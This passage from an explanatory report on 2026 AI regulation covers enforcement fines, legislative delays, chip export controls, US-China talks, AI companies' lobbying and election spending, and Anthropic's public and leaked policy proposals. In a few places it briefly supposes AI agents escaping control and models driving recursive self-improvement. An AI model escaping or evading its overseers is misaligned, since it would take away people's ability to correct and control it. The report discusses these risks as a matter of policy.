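State fines are far smaller. The same company would take in enough revenue to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million in about nine minutes, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in 26 minutes. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would need about 18 hours to take in $1 million. A state could seek several fines for several violations, and a public case would damage the company's reputation.

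The deterrent is even weaker if the company might not get caught. If the Commission caught one violation in five, the expected cost of the maximum fine would be about 2.2 days' revenue. Releasing a model two months early could easily be worth more than that.

Keeping a company out of the EU market could cost it much more than the maximum fine. If it earns a fifth of its revenue there, the revenue lost to a ban on all its models would match the maximum fine after 55 days and reach nearly seven times the fine after a year. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would no longer use computing power to serve those customers.

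The Kill Switch Act's fines are also more effective against smaller companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 12% for one that earns $60 billion. The larger company could pay the fine and keep operating, unless a court enforced the order.

### Laws take years, models take weeks

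The table compares how long several rules took to become enforceable.

| Rule | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| California SB 53 | Introduction of its predecessor SB 1047, February 2024 | In force, January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 months |
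| Illinois SB 315 | Governor's signature, July 2026 | Audits become compulsory, January 2028 | 18 months |
| US export order | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | 3 days |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, began a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June and started releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At that pace, about one model every ten weeks, the company would release roughly eight more between the signing of the Illinois law and the date the law's audits become compulsory. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", in a story the Los Angeles Times published.

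This comparison makes the law look slower than it needs to be, because legislators do not have to pass a new law for every model. SB 53 applies to models that nobody had built when Newsom signed it. The problem is more serious when the technology changes in a way legislators did not anticipate. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after the models became widely used.

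A legislature can reduce this problem by setting general duties and letting an agency update the technical standards. This works only if the agency has experts who can write good standards quickly. The US export order shows that governments can act fast once they have the authority, but speed is less useful if they don't know which models to stop.

### What national rules can do about foreign developers

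A government can regulate foreign companies that want customers in its territory. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover any frontier developer whose models are available in those states, which in practice means almost every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The EU AI Act similarly covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU. A company that values those markets has a reason to follow the stricter rule everywhere, since building separate versions of a model may cost more.

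This is much less effective against a developer that can do without the market, or one that lets anyone download its model. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models, so people in Italy could still download and run them, and punishing the company would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

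Export controls on chips can reach foreign developers before they train a frontier model, because training one takes large numbers of advanced chips and the United States controls much of the technology behind them. The controls could slow a Chinese company that no American safety law covers. However, they do not make the company test its models, and they may encourage China to build its own chips.

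The enforcement record is also mixed. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until the department issued a rule against this in November.

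The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slow enforcement can be. Commerce Department agents had been investigating it for suspected smuggling for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after a scandal over the company's links to Nvidia's chief executive. The department said it had followed proper procedure. Some members of Congress now want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

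### Talks between governments

Only an agreement between governments could apply the same limit to American and Chinese developers. In September 2026, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not require either country's companies to test or delay a model.

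The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country decide how to apply those principles to private companies. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel can publish evidence about the risks but cannot enter a laboratory or stop a training run.

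A treaty limiting frontier training would need a way to detect violations. Inspectors could look for large data centres and track advanced chips, which are easier to find than software. They would still have to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial work on the same machines, and both governments would have to let outsiders into some of their most sensitive facilities.

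## What AI companies say and spend on regulation, and whether to believe them

AI companies help decide how strong their regulators will be. They draft bills, lobby lawmakers and, often through their executives and investors, pay for election campaigns. By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly asking for limits on their own industry.

Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, because asking for a rule makes a company look responsible but does not constrain it unless somebody writes the rule and enforces it. US companies have to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions, a listed subject does not show whether the company supported or opposed a bill. A company's position on a specific bill reveals more, especially if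 the company did not expect that position to become public.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic released a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026 alongside an essay by Amodei. Under the framework, developers would test their models, publish the results, have an independent evaluator review them, and protect model weights from theft. The government could block dangerous models, and fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that makes the other dangers worse.

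Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and that tougher ones may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

His essay of 30 November went further and proposed five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describe:

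1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block its release, and also its training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside assessors roughly the access that employees have.
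4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to help build a better one. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Pacing: companies may not train or deploy increasingly capable models until they meet matching safety standards.

The waiting period could matter at the industry's current pace. OpenAI has been releasing a model about every ten weeks. If a lab finished a much better model that often, a 90-day wait would stop each model from helping to develop the next one, and a 60-day wait would leave it about ten days to help. But older models could still be used for that work during the wait.

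Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He would combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Those measures would also protect Anthropic from some of its competitors.

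He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from being sued.

### OpenAI's memo and the employees' letter

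On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also propose requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The memo describes the collective action problem when it says that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

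The memo leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. The memo suggests setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. OpenAI published its own scores, but outsiders cannot verify them.

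In September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States leading the work, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. That month, Altman also said his company would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026).

AI company employees had already taken up the idea in July 2026, when they signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei used in the title of his September essay. The letter asks for slower progress, not a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes AI safety researcher Daniel Eth's interpretation that most signatories want better chatbots and medicine but not superintelligence in 2027. He also quotes a commentator who supports the aim but has no idea how anyone would measure the speed of progress.

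The letter is somewhat better evidence of real concern than an executive's essay, because employees who ask for slower progress may annoy their employer and reduce the value of their shares. But it is weaker evidence about what the companies will do, since the signatories don't control lobbying budgets.

### The bill that Anthropic did not publish

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. Its provisions on evaluators and state laws also look weaker than those in Anthropic's public summary of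 the framework. The table compares the draft with what Anthropic and Amodei said in public.

| | Framework, June | Draft bill, October | Essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government has legal authority to block or deter deployment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that there is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The government can block release, training and internal use through a defined administrative process |
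| Evaluators | Qualified and independent, with standards that government and industry develop | Register with the department and certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state frontier safety laws | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

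Under the draft, the court would not have to give weight to the opinion of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might hurt the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The department could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

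The draft had better rules on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and it included ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic also had a reason to want a judge involved, since the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in June without publishing its reasons. But a law could let an agency block a model temporarily and give the company a quick hearing in court. That would protect the company without making the public wait for a judge before the model was blocked.

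Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and Anthropic promised to revise the bill. The company's head of federal affairs admitted that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". The November essay may be a sincere correction, but Bullock doubts it. Although he likes the essay, he says the leaked draft bill is the only federal AI safety bill that Anthropic has supported, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. As a test, he proposes that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

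### Company positions on state laws

California's SB 1047 was an early test of AI companies' stated support for regulation. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured a new agency to license powerful AI models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which California legislators passed in 2024, and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported it. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

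Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. After they made substantial changes of this kind, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Its reasons matched those Amodei gives for his caution in those years. Still, Anthropic now wants a capable regulator, and it helped to remove one from this bill.

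The companies were friendlier to the narrower laws that followed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law, before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had made equivalent commitments to the federal government or under the EU's code of practice. Both companies expressed support for New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it, and both asked for a federal standard.

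The companies differed more over preemption. Amodei publicly fought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them. In March of that year, OpenAI had asked the federal government to exempt companies from state rules if they cooperated with federal testing. A single national rule is a reasonable aim, but a company that supports preemption before Congress has agreed on a strong law risks getting no effective rule.

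### What the companies spend

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that from July to September, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a quarterly record. The companies use different accounting methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

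These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in the quarter as it spent on computing power and infrastructure every half hour. A company can keep a lobbying office in Washington without sacrificing anything important, and a larger budget does not show whether it supports or opposes regulation. OpenAI's lobbying, for instance, covered cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

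Election spending was far larger and easier to interpret. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts, took opposite sides:

- Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its backers include Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections.
- Public First wants stricter rules. Its backers include Anthropic and Amodei. It spent more than $63 million by its own count.

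Those totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The combined sum would fund CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, for more than 11 years at its current budget. A central dispute between the two sides is whether federal law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a New York Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused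 Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI. If other legislators concluded that writing such a law could end their careers, the campaign may have had an effect well beyond New York.

The results in November do not show that either network bought much influence. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, but many of its candidates held safe seats, and most of its riskier picks lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely avoided spending directly on general election contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI committees had changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

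Executives' donations do not always reflect company policy. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, but he also signed OpenAI's memo on limits. In September he backed out of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million. He may have changed his mind about regulation or expected the money to be wasted.

### Companies cannot treat a missing regulator as an outside fact

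Those who think AI companies must reconcile competition with safety themselves argue that a capable regulator may not appear in time. When a company makes this argument, its own actions partly determine whether one does. If it lobbies to keep an agency weak, it cannot then cite that weakness as a reason to trust voluntary limits.

We can also use companies' lobbying to check the claim that competition keeps them from being careful. In the earlier example of two labs that both skip testing, a lab would lose 15 by testing alone but gain 5 from a rule requiring both to test. A lab that skips testing only because of competition should welcome the rule, because supporting it does not put the lab behind its rival.

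A lab that would gain from a rule may still not pay for a campaign to get it. If the campaign costs 8 and each of two labs would gain 5 from the rule, neither would fund the campaign alone, although together they would gain 10. Weak support for regulation can therefore come from a separate collective action problem, and it does not prove that a company is insincere. Active opposition is harder to excuse this way. A company that spends money against a rule must think the rule is badly designed, that the company would do better in the race than under the rule, or that the danger is small.

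No company controls how AI is regulated. Anthropic could not have stopped Andreessen from funding candidates, and Trump has opposed strict rules for reasons of his own. But companies can give evaluators access, publish the data that lawmakers need, lend experts to testing bodies and support bills that would bind them. A company that has done these things can say much more credibly that regulation came too late.

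### The regulatory capture objection

David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, thinks Anthropic's support for regulation is a trick. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a FINRA for AI, an industry body under government supervision, as a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects that under such a body, models would wait in line for approval while China wins.

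His objection combines three claims: the rules would favour large companies, the companies want them for that reason, and the rules would therefore fail.

The rules could favour large companies, because many compliance costs do not grow with a company's size. If tests, audits and reports cost $10 million a year, that would be half the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in revenue, 2% for a company with $500 million, and less than 0.02% for one with $60 billion.

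Exemptions remove most of this problem. The start-up would pay nothing under Anthropic's framework, which would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, counters that rules that apply only to labs with large legal teams let those labs write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. A new company would also come under the rules just as it became a serious rival. High thresholds and outside control over the tests would limit the problem, but the largest labs would keep some influence because they know the most about the technology.

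Anthropic would probably benefit if customers and governments preferred regulated models, but outsiders can't know how much that motivates its leaders to advocate regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents accusations of regulatory capture as a downside the company has faced for this advocacy.

The leaked draft fits Sacks's theory badly. A company that wanted a slow approval system to hold back its rivals would have asked for one in private as well as in public, but Anthropic's draft would have made it hard for the government to block any company's model. The draft fits a different kind of capture, in which a company accepts regulation but tries to keep the regulator weak. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it feared that the government could not enforce rules on everyone.

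Critics of regulation have interests too. Venture capitalists profit when the start-ups they fund avoid expensive rules. Sacks himself said on his podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and job losses were legitimate worries, although he thought companies were exaggerating them.

A company's self-interest in supporting a rule does not mean the rule will fail. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bootleggers and Baptists both favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. The bootleggers' support did not show whether the bans reduced drinking. Similarly, a test for biological weapons risk can protect the public even if the company that proposed it hopes to gain customers.

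The length of the queues Sacks worries about would depend on how many experts the regulator has. If six companies each released a model every ten weeks, the regulator would have about 31 models a year to review. If each review took a team 30 days, three teams could keep up, but a single team could finish only about 12 a year and the queue would grow by 19 a year. Licensed private evaluators could add capacity.

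Capture is still a danger, because an AI regulator would depend on the labs for knowledge, as the aviation regulator did on Boeing. thezvi doubts that a law could stop a company from writing a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy alongside it. Capture would be less likely if the regulator had independent funding, published its reasons for each decision, and employed staff who could repeat the companies' tests. Without a regulator, the companies would have even more control over the rules.

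Le Pogam also asks who would control officials with the power to shut models down. The Commerce Department's unexplained order against Anthropic in June shows why the question matters. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

### The opposite criticism: the proposals are too weak

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Casar wrote in response to Amodei's November essay that laws are better than blog posts. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff and said that easing off the accelerator is not enough.

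Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI made a narrower criticism, quoted in Common Dreams. He thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A lab that obeyed a 60-day wait could still make each new model a much bigger improvement than the last. The essay's fifth principle might prevent that, but only if someone can determine how high the safety standard should be for each capability.

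Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail. Companies might then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is also an argument about regulatory capture, but it leads to the opposite conclusion from Sacks's.

Some of the strongest distrust comes from people who have left the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, quit OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future models, left the same year and said safety had taken a back seat to products. Leike then joined Anthropic, so not everyone who loses faith in one company distrusts the whole industry. Former employees know more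 than outsiders about how a company makes decisions, but their knowledge goes out of date and their accounts may reflect a personal dispute.

To ban superintelligence, legislators would have to define it well enough for a company to know when to stop, and a regulator would have to recognise it before the model existed. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, which is Amodei's main objection. thezvi asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his objection is about enforcement, which a treaty could address. Otherwise, he must think the benefits of continuing justify the risk even without a foreign rival.

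The temporary pause in the bill would also change what companies want from Congress. At present, they can keep developing models while lawmakers argue, so a company that dislikes regulation benefits from delay. Under the bill, they could not resume advanced development until federal rules existed, which would give them a strong reason to help create a regulator quickly and an equally strong reason to accept a weak one.
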